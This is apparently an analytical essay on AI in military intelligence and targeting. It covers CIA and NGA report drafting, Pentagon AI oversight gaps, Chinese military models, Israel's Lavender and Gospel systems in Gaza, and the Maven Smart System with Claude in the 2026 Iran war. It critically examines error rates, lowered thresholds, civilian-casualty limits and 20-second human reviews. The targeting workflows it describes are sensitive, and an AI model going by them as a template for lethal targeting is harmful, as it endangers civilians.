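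The agency did not release the template. From Whitworth's description, image recognition probably produces many of these products, with little or no prose from a language model. He didn't say that the label gives an error rate, which a commander would need to decide how far to trust the product. He did name targeting, warning and safe navigation as areas where a person may need to double-check the model, so the agency apparently doesn't consider full automation suitable for everything.

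Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the NGA's associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that computer vision goes through the agency's images first and helps analysts choose which to open, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. The agency then feeds the analysts' observations back into its AI systems. This should correct many wrong labels, but it is less likely to correct missed objects because analysts will seldom open images in which the model found nothing. The agency has also given analysts and support staff generative AI, which writes text and code. It acknowledged risks but said training, guidelines and oversight could reduce them, ExecutiveGov reported.

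On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that in the previous year the agency had run more than 300 AI projects and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The claim about the report is the agency's best known, and other outlets put it more strongly. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* called it "fully autonomous". Ellis may have meant that, but the public accounts don't include the report's subject, its length, or who checked it before it went out. The term is also ambiguous, because in American usage an "intelligence report" can be an account of what one source supplied or a finished assessment, which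 is much harder to write well.

Ellis said that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analysis software will draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. He said the software would not "do the thinking for our analysts". But choosing what goes into the key judgments, which busy readers are more likely to read than any other part of an assessment, is a large part of the thinking. An analyst who starts from a competent draft may never consider the explanation she would have reached on her own.

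MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reported that by September he was saying the CIA already gives its officers advanced models. His director, John Ratcliffe, had defended the pace of adoption that summer. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes Ratcliffe as saying that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist". He is right, but the agency can correct course only if someone notices the errors, and it can take years to show that an assessment of a foreign government's plans was wrong.

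Officials often cite the volume of data and the lack of time. The deputy head of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, has said that the days of humans in the loop "are over" (Mesch, 2025, *NRO deputy*). The office expects orders of magnitude more data and more satellites. Greg Ryckman of the DIA said that agencies have to deliver accurate assessments much faster as AI increasingly supports targeting for long-range weapons (ExecutiveGov, *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data*). Shorter deadlines make drafting tools more attractive but leave analysts less time to read the reports those tools cite.

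### The Government Accountability Office's ten projects

The Government Accountability Office report of 14 October 2026, which found some project officials unsure about monitoring after deployment, gives a rare outside view of military AI projects. In late November Russian outlets described a report by the office on ten example projects, probably the same one. Most of the projects they listed recognise targets or steer drones, but Argumenty i Fakty also described two that are closer to an analyst's work. US Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are building a system of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) that combines data from different sources behind a language model. The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents to help small units make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters. Such a unit would also find it hard to check an answer with anyone else.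 According to Vesti's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские дроны*, which credits the news agency RIA Novosti, both projects are still under development or on trial, while intelligence agencies already use AI to search satellite images and video for military objects.

None of these accounts gives an accuracy figure for any project. KJZZ reported that six of the ten officials the auditors surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in the field. That is arguably reassuring, since any such project has risks, and it would be useful to know why the other four did not say the same.

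The auditors found that the office meant to help with such problems had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's own plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its organisers were busy writing guidance on generative AI. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and define the council's duties, but had done neither by 22 October. In November it renamed the parent office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

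### What Directive 203 requires

American intelligence agencies already have standards that address most of the errors described above. Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose current form dates from 2015, requires analytic products to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate the underlying information from analysts' assumptions and judgments, and consider alternative explanations. Analysts must also use all available relevant information, and a search cut off at ten passages can easily miss some of it.

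The directive defines "likely" as a chance of 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" as 80 to 95, and "almost certainly" as 95 to 99. A language model that replaces "likely" with "very likely" to avoid repetition has changed the estimate. The directive also separates the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment, and tells analysts not to put both in the same sentence. For example, an analyst may judge an attack "likely" but have low confidence because the sources are few and poor. A language model can write "high confidence" even when no one has weighed the sources.

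The NGA's label partly meets this standard because it discloses the method. A draft with citations also partly meets it, since a reader can follow the links. Neither establishes that the source was credible or that anyone looked for an alternative explanation. The CIA plans to have software compare drafts with tradecraft standards, which could catch a missing source description or a probability word that differs from the one in the original report. The software is less likely to catch a source description that is wrong. If it works from the same ten passages as the drafter, it also cannot detect relevant information that those passages leave out.

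Human analysts also fail these standards. In February 2026 the CIA ordered 19 products from the past decade to be retracted or substantially revised, which an advisory board had picked from hundreds. The CIA (2026) said they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The president appoints that board, and judgments about political bias are open to dispute, so 19 is not a fair estimate of how often human analysts go wrong. The retractions also complicate retrieval, because someone has to remove each withdrawn product from every index and then find the later reports that quoted it.

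### What is known about the Chinese military

The People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, publishes nothing about its intelligence work comparable to Ellis's speeches. Outsiders rely on patents, research papers and procurement notices, most of which show what someone wants or proposes.

The fullest public study of Chinese military intelligence and generative AI is *Artificial Eyes* (2025) by Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company. It describes a December 2024 patent application from the Academy of Military Sciences for a military language model. The model would learn from intercepts, satellite images, informants' reports and public sources, and would help at every stage of intelligence work. A patent application doesn't require a working product. Chinese military researchers had earlier built ChatBIT, a model for gathering intelligence and answering questions, on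 Llama, a public model from the American company Meta. They published a paper about ChatBIT in 2024, but no public evidence shows that any unit used it.

Procurement notices are somewhat better evidence because they involve money. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years, including many for tools to process intelligence and support decisions. The requests show what units wanted, and the awards show that a supplier agreed to a contract. Both sets end just before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025, so they reveal little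 about DeepSeek's later spread.

Reuters found about a dozen 2025 tenders from military bodies that named DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen models. In June 2025, a senior American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records. His count also included organisations linked to the defence industry, which may explain much of the difference, and Reuters could not verify it. A tender can also mention DeepSeek only to require that a new server be able to run it.

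There is little evidence of models in actual use. Recorded Future concluded that the Chinese military had probably begun to adopt DeepSeek's models for intelligence work. It found at least one contractor that claimed to have supplied the military with a system based on them, though contractors have an obvious reason to make such claims. Chinese press reports from early 2025 describe military hospitals using DeepSeek, but to suggest treatments rather than to analyse intelligence. No public source confirms that any particular Chinese unit relies on DeepSeek or Qwen to analyse intelligence, and none gives an error rate.

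Such a unit may still exist, because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and a military unit can download one and run it on a closed network without a contract or the company's knowledge. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", however, and a model trained to avoid certain answers about Taiwan could mislead an officer who needs a frank one. If engineers notice this behaviour, they can retrain an open model to remove some of it.

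## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. During the bombing of Gaza that followed, Israeli intelligence officers used software to propose buildings for attack and to score people as suspected militants.

Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from two investigations by the Jerusalem journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) on six intelligence officers who had used such systems in the war. All the sources are anonymous. The Guardian also ran a story on Lavender, but +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so its story is not independent confirmation.

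### Buildings, people and homes

The Gospel, *Habsora* in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, the system's algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks, and give the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. Image recognition can pick out tiny changes across years of satellite pictures that may mean Hamas has buried a launcher or dug a tunnel under a field. A former military leader who worked on the systems said this cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets the recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the army's "target bank".

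+972 Magazine's sources said the Gospel also recommended the homes of suspected militants as targets. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) suggests that if many reports about one man mention the same address, the software could offer that address to an officer who is interested in him. The address will often be his family's home. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, inferred this from public statements and had no access to the software.

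According to Abraham's sources, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It used surveillance data on most of the 2.3 million residents to find people who resembled known operatives. The full list of characteristics it used is secret, but Yossi Sariel, then commander of the signals intelligence unit 8200, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, though many civilians do the last two in a war.

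Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 lecture by Unit 8200's head of data science, and believes the tool he described was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning. Only known militants are labelled in its training data. The unlabelled people are mostly civilians, but they include the undiscovered militants whom the officers want to find. The model therefore has no confirmed civilians to learn from, and can only estimate how likely a person is to have been labelled a militant already.

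Suppose, to invent some figures, that 10,000 of 30,000 militants are on file. If they are a random third of all militants, then for a person with characteristics *x*

P(on file | *x*) = ⅓ × P(militant | *x*)

and developers can multiply the model's estimate by three to get the probability they want. This fails if the people on file differ from the rest. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The file probably contained too many senior ones, yet most of the people Lavender went on to mark were junior. A junior militant may well have more in common with a policeman on the next street than with a brigade commander.

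A third tool, Where's Daddy?, used phone locations to alert an officer when a marked man entered his family's home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details. It argues that phone location is too inaccurate for this purpose, and that people often change phones in a war. An alert can also go out of date. One source told +972 Magazine about a target who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., he had moved elsewhere with his family, but two other families with children were in the building.

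### A hundred targets a day

The best-known claim about speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff. He told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army's AI-based targeting directorate had produced 100 new targets a day during the May 2021 fighting, whereas in the past the army had at times produced 50 a year in Gaza. The Jewish Press (2024) dates the interview to 30 June 2023, three months before the war.

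Kochavi's comparison probably exaggerates what the software did. He was comparing quiet years with a war, and the directorate also had hundreds of officers and soldiers. In 2014, five years before it set up the directorate, Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza, which would have taken a century to compile at 50 a year.

The number of targets the military struck is a better guide. The totals below come from +972 Magazine, and the last column shows them divided by the number of days.

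| Fighting in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| First 35 days of the 2023 war | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Intelligence officers who had served in the 2014 and 2021 operations said that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it kept up at least twice the pace of any earlier operation for five weeks. The Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, partly explains how. Two people familiar with the operation said that the military used the Gospel to refill the target bank quickly, and so could continue without a pause. The article mentions "hundreds" of additional targets, which would have lasted only a day or two at that pace, so officers must have refilled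 the bank repeatedly or found many targets by other means.

The military says that speed did not reduce accuracy. It claims that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). It has not published the evidence needed to test this claim, such as how many recommendations analysts rejected or how many strikes hit what the target file described.

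### What the 10 per cent error rate measures

Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak. The military denies that a kill list of this kind exists. Abraham's sources also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that the system was 90 per cent accurate. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking the reasons behind each name. News reports quote the remaining 10 per cent as the error rate, but its meaning depends on which group of people it is a share of.

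In this invented example, there are 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are militants, and a system is right 90 per cent of the time about both groups:

- Militants marked: 0.90 × 30,000 = 27,000
- Other men marked: 0.10 × 470,000 = 47,000
- Precision: 27,000 / (27,000 + 47,000) ≈ 36 per cent

Nearly two in three of the men on this list are not militants. To reach 90 per cent precision, the system could mark only 3,000 other men along with the 27,000 militants. That is a false-positive rate of 3,000 / 470,000, or about 0.6 per cent, so the system would have to classify more than 99 in 100 of the non-militants correctly.

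The reported 90 per cent appears to be precision, because the staff sampled people whom Lavender had already marked. If so, the example's 36 per cent does not apply to Lavender, and one in ten people on the list at that time was there by mistake. That would be 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed, but there are several reasons to think the true number was higher.

The staff had no complete membership list to check the names against, so they presumably judged each one from the same kinds of intelligence Lavender had used. It is also unclear what they counted as correct, because Abraham writes in one place that they checked for "affiliation with Hamas" and in another that they checked for membership of the military wing. The difference matters because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed its police and rescue workers. A source who had worked with the data scientists said they had trained Lavender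 partly on data from civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct result.

The size of the list is another reason to doubt the 90 per cent figure. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even if Lavender had found all of them, they would make up only 81 per cent of the 37,000 names on the list at its longest. Islamic Jihad's fighters could account for some of the difference, and the estimate may have been too low, but 90 per cent still looks optimistic for a list of that size.

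Lowering the threshold also reduces precision, as it does with Maven's detectors. B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked "at a lower threshold", and that with a broader definition the system began to mark police and civil defence staff. In another invented example, suppose that a list of 20,000 names is 90 per cent right, and that a lower threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are militants. The longer list then contains 2,000 + 6,800 = 8,800 mistakes, or 24 per cent of the names. An officer who still quoted 90 per cent would greatly overstate the accuracy of the new names.

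Even if the threshold had not changed, the sample's result would not have stayed valid for long. Hundreds of thousands of people fled their homes that autumn, and many lost their phones or gave them to relatives. To notice a decline in accuracy, the army would have had to keep checking who had died in its strikes. According to +972 Magazine, it stopped these checks for junior militants to save time.

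### The 20-second review

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. Because the armed groups have no women members, he checked only that the target was a man, sometimes by listening to a voice recording. A separate estimate of civilian deaths followed. He said the check missed most of Lavender's errors, which happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

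The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) contains the military's full reply. The military describes Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It says its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. It also denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

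The two accounts of the review conflict less than they first appear to, because the military describes what its directives require and B. describes what he did. Elliott points out that the military did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. He thinks it likely that the army built these tools to help analysts and that, in the anger and haste after 7 October, officers began to treat the output itself as the validation. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, defend the process. They say that senior intelligence officers and lawyers review the software's recommendations, which are only a preliminary step, and Mimran adds that the reviewers sometimes send targets back. But this description may fit planned strikes on important targets better than strikes on thousands of junior militants.

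The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In the 2023 lecture, the head of data science described a tool that rated people by their similarity to known militants, and said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. That fits with calling the tool an aid to analysts, but ranking people by how closely they resemble militants is a prediction in any ordinary sense. Four days after Abraham's report, a military spokesman defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024).

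One intelligence officer defended the brief check to Abraham by saying that there is no time in war to build a case against every junior militant. Ten minutes on each of 37,000 names comes to about 6,200 hours, which 100 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in eight days. An hour on each name would take them about six and a half weeks. The officer was probably right that a full investigation of everyone on the list was impossible at the pace commanders wanted, but a check long enough to ask who was currently using the phone seems feasible, and feasibility is the standard for the duty to verify.

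Elliott doubts that lawyers could have kept up either. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Based on Mimran's estimate of at most 50 military lawyers in all, Elliott guesses that ten were on duty for targeting at any time. That would have left each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which may be enough for a known rocket site with a recent file but is hardly enough for a family home.

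In a comment under the article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that the law does not require a lawyer to look at every file. He had reviewed thousands himself, and said that well-trained commanders can apply the rules and ask for advice when unsure. He also warned against building an analysis on unnamed sources. His point about the law is fair, but it makes the intelligence officers' check more important, and B. says that check had shrunk to 20 seconds. Experiments such as one at West Point test whether people trust machine advice too much of their own accord, whereas in Gaza the army told them to, if Abraham's sources are right.

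### Thresholds and casualty limits

Noah Sylvia, a research fellow at the London think tank RUSI, argues in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that inaccurate targeting "must be blamed solely on human choices". Much of the evidence supports him. Before the war, the Israeli army attacked private homes only to target senior militants. After 7 October, it allowed such attacks on any member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. For junior men it preferred cheaper, unguided bombs, which could bring down a whole house on the people inside.

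Commanders also decided what kinds of building to attack. Of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed in the first five days, the military's spokesman classed 1,329 as "power targets", which are high-rises and public buildings. Israel had struck nine power targets in its entire 2021 operation. Software could help find power targets, but commanders chose to strike them on this scale. Sources told +972 Magazine that the strikes were meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The military maintained that all the attacks had legitimate military targets.

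One of Abraham's sources said that officers could kill up to 20 civilians along with a junior militant, and another put the limit at 15. B. recalled that the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five and then rose again. The military replied that it assesses each strike individually and does not approve expected civilian deaths by category. The New York Times separately supported the sources' account in December 2024, when it reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. By comparison, the American general Peter Gersten said that in the campaign against Islamic State the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

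A hypothetical example shows why the limit matters. Suppose officers order 1,000 strikes on marked men, each at home with ten civilians. If the list is 90 per cent right, the strikes kill 900 militants, 100 men marked by mistake and 10,000 other people, so 10,100 civilians die. If the list were perfect, all 1,000 marked men would be militants, but 10,000 civilians would still die. Cancelling the 100 mistaken strikes without replacing them would save 1,100 civilians. A limit of five civilians per strike would rule out all 1,000 strikes. B. complained that the limit of five made it very difficult to attack, because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family inside.

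A limit on civilian deaths works only if someone can count the people in the house. According to +972 Magazine, software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half the district had left, a house with 24 residents would be counted as holding 12 and fall under a limit of 15. But families tend to leave together, so the house is more likely to contain nobody or all 24, and perhaps relatives from elsewhere as well. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. Human Rights Watch found what looks like data for such estimates in the source code of a public Israeli military website, including population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

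Sylvia's "solely" still goes too far. When the army could bomb only a few dozen senior men at home, officers could investigate each one. Extending that rule to tens of thousands of junior men would have had much less effect if nobody could identify them or tell when they were at home. Lavender and Where's Daddy? made the rule usable on a large scale. The sources describe a cycle in which commanders demanded more targets, officers lowered the threshold, and the software supplied more names. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Every software flaw results from somebody's choice, so blaming only human choices does not help to decide whether to change the model, the threshold or the casualty limit.

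B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". A grieving analyst may see militants where there are none, but people in the same state of mind set the threshold and the casualty limits. Several of Abraham's sources described the atmosphere as vengeful.

The number of people who died because of Lavender is unknown. Gaza's health ministry counted some 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks of the war, but no public record shows how many died in strikes on targets found by Lavender, by the Gospel or by people using neither. The sources also disagree about when the army used Lavender most. Some say the army gave blanket approval to its lists about two weeks into the war. Another, E., said that mass strikes on junior militants took place only in the first week or two. A third said that the army began tracking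 everyone on the list a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The accounts may differ because the sources served in different units. If E. is right, though, the mass strikes were nearly over when the army gave blanket approval to the lists.

### Reporting from late 2024 onwards

According to Ynet's summary, the Washington Post investigation also raised the concern that Unit 8200's emphasis on AI may have weakened its human intelligence. Sariel resigned in September 2024 and accepted personal responsibility for the intelligence failure of 7 October. *Militarised AI*, published in the London Review of Books in January 2025, notes former Israeli security officials' point that none of the new applications had prevented the attack. That is true, but it is weak evidence about Lavender, since a tool for rating individuals was unlikely to reveal the date of an assault.

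In late November 2024, a Google employee asked for access to the company's Gemini models on the Israeli military's behalf, Common Dreams reported, citing documents the Post had obtained. The military wanted to build its own assistant for processing documents and audio. Another American supplier, Microsoft, withdrew some services from an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025 over the unit's surveillance of Palestinians.

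In August 2025 journalists reported figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database that named about 47,000 people as members of the two armed groups. It listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. On these figures, named militants would make up about 17 per cent of the dead. The military disputed the figures, and the database count leaves out fighters whom Israel killed without identifying them. The figures also cover every cause of death in the war, from air strikes to ground fighting, so they cannot show Lavender's error rate.

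## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 38 days before a ceasefire, or about 342 a day, a slower pace than Israel's in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. The Pentagon says its staffs relied on the Maven Smart System. Most of what outsiders know about Maven's use in Iran comes from named officials who run the system or fight with it, unlike the evidence on Lavender. These officials have also been asking Congress for money to expand military AI.

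### One screen instead of eight or nine

Before the Maven Smart System, analysts moved between eight or nine separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven, said people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The platform puts the data on one map. Palantir cites more than 150 sources in its demonstrations, including satellite photographs, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources by 2024.

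Public descriptions of how officers use the map come mainly from demonstrations and exercises, not from the war. Image models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A clinic presumably gets a blue outline only if someone has registered it as protected.

Confirmed objects go onto a target list. In the platform's Target Workbench, users approve or reject targets, put them in order and send orders to weapon systems, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. Another program, the AI Asset Tasking Recommender, proposes an aircraft or launcher and a munition for each target. Users can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The choice of criteria matters because ranking by time alone could put a jet with a large bomb above a slower drone whose small missile would spare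 neighbouring flats.

After the strike, the platform stores the damage assessment. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the platform can also review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If a report wrongly records a destroyed depot as intact, the depot could presumably return to the list.

Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, an analysis by Vincent Carchidi, argues that "AI targeting system" is the wrong name for Maven because the platform also includes ordinary databases and planning software. Putting 179 feeds on one map probably saves a lot of time without any machine learning. When officials describe what AI achieved in Iran, they rarely separate its effects from those of the ordinary software.

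### What Claude added

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would offer Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, on classified networks. Maven's users use the model through Palantir's AI software. One tool answers questions about documents users upload, and another provides assistants that can access the organisation's data.

Officials have confirmed few details of how staffs used these tools in Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that forces used the Maven Smart System to conduct strikes. A Pentagon spokesperson said the system can search libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, but declined to give examples from the war, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026). Neither official named Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering,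 came closer when he said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI. CSIS says Anthropic's models had powered Maven's language functions until then.

The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises a Washington Post report that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian added that Palantir's system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The Decoder's summary doesn't attribute these claims to any named official. The claims also describe Maven with Claude built into it, so they don't show which functions Claude performed and which the rest of Maven did.

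Carchidi, relying on the Economist journalist Shashank Joshi, describes a smaller role for Claude, in which it coordinates other parts of the platform but doesn't recommend targets directly. He says Maven could work without Claude if people did more steps by hand, though he calls his picture of the platform's structure somewhat speculative. The disagreement affects where a reviewer should look for errors. If Claude ranked targets itself, a report that its search missed could change the order of the list, but if it only passed an officer's request to separate ranking software, the reviewer would need to examine that software and its data.

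Usage figures suggest that Claude was added late and that staffs adopted it quickly. During the war, month-to-month use of the platform rose by 38 per cent on unclassified networks and 89 per cent on classified ones. Peak daily consumption of tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write, rose by 4,425 per cent, or about 45-fold, and at one point reached roughly 20 billion. That would be about 30 million pages of text, although a model often processes the same page many times, and software agents can use tokens without anyone typing a question.

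### Counting the targets

The American totals for targets struck are consistent when read in chronological order. Pentagon officials said on 2 March that forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Terrill, in Military Times, gives the officials' figure for the first 96 hours. Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* covers the first ten days, and U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) covers the first 29. The Pentagon gave the final total at a briefing on 8 April, the first day of the ceasefire, as reported in Defense One's *Hegseth declares ‘decisive military victory’ in Iran* (2026), and accounts dated 9 April repeat it.

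| Time since the war began | Targets struck so far | Added since the row above | Added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 96 hours | 2,000 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 10 days | 5,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 29 days | 11,000 | 6,000 | 316 |
| 38 days | 13,000 | 2,000 | 222 |

Each total is given as "more than" a number, so the daily rates are approximate. The announcements also don't define "target", so an air base could count as one target or as forty. Defense One describes the 13,000 as strikes, and the number of targets would be lower if some needed several strikes.

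The 96-hour figure comes with a stronger claim, that officials used Maven to "identify and bomb" more than 2,000 targets. That number is more likely the total for those four days than the number of targets the software discovered. If the platform holds the target list, officials can credit it with every strike, including one on a headquarters that analysts have known about for twenty years.

### One target every 86 seconds

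A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that pace does not by itself show that they weren't checked properly. If checking each one took two staff-hours, enough to read the folder, find a recent picture and compare a second source, the day's targets would take 2,000 staff-hours, or 250 people working an eight-hour shift.

The number of bombs dropped in a day doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because staffs can find and approve targets well before the strikes. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening attack followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. In ten weeks, for example, five analysts working 40 hours a week could do 2,000 hours of checking.

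Early checks go out of date, so someone needs to recheck each target shortly before the attack. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 staff-hours, which 21 people could complete in one shift. This seems feasible for a large headquarters, but that doesn't show that Central Command did it. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a school in Minab, reportedly because of outdated intelligence.

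Preparation explains less about targets that appeared during the war. Caine said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, LatestLY reported. A Pentagon briefing transcribed by Iran Watch gives a new launcher, a new location or a new troop formation as examples. Four thousand in 38 days is about 105 a day, or one every 14 minutes. At two staff-hours each, they would occupy only 26 people a day. But a launcher may drive away within minutes, so either several people have to do the work at once or someone has to skip part of it.

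Staff may have added some of the other 9,000 targets to the list after the war began. They can add a factory in the third week, for example, and still plan the attack over several days. The published totals don't show how many targets they added after 28 February.

### How much of the tempo AI explains

AI probably explains little of the first day's total, because Caine's planners had prepared that attack and had the aircraft and missiles to carry it out. Central Command described its force as the largest concentration of American firepower in the region in a generation. By 28 March, that force had flown more than 11,000 combat flights, about one for each target struck. Some of those flights would not have dropped bombs, and drones and missiles also hit targets, but a campaign of this size needs thousands of flights however quickly a computer compiles the target list.

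The kinds of target also suggest that earlier intelligence work played a large role. The White House's count, which Klare reports, includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Together these make up about 38 per cent of the total. Factories and most headquarters stay in one place, so intelligence agencies can watch them for years.

Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, said in March that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, it could have produced the opening day's target list in an hour and the whole war's list in 13. If his figure is even roughly right, something other than Maven's speed limited the number of strikes. The daily strike rate fell by more than three quarters over the war, although the software presumably did not slow down. Possible limits include munitions, aircraft, approvals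 and the number of targets worth striking.

Fast target production may still have kept the campaign going, as the Gospel reportedly did in Gaza. American forces had struck about 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March, when President Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target", and they went on to strike another 7,500. Trump may have been exaggerating, Maven may have helped staffs find new targets, or commanders may have accepted less important ones. Political leaders did not encourage restraint. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth had called for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace.

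CSIS nevertheless describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but gives no earlier count for comparison. The same explainer cites an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book who said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. RUSI considers the rate of precision strikes unprecedented in modern American history, but says only that AI "seemingly" enabled it. The case for a large AI contribution is strongest for the hundred or so dynamic targets a day, where a few minutes could decide whether an attack was possible. To measure that contribution, researchers would need records of how long each target spent at each step, with and without the software.

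### Twenty people and two thousand

The evidence usually cited for Maven's efficiency predates the war. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown's CSET, Probasco (2024) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff.

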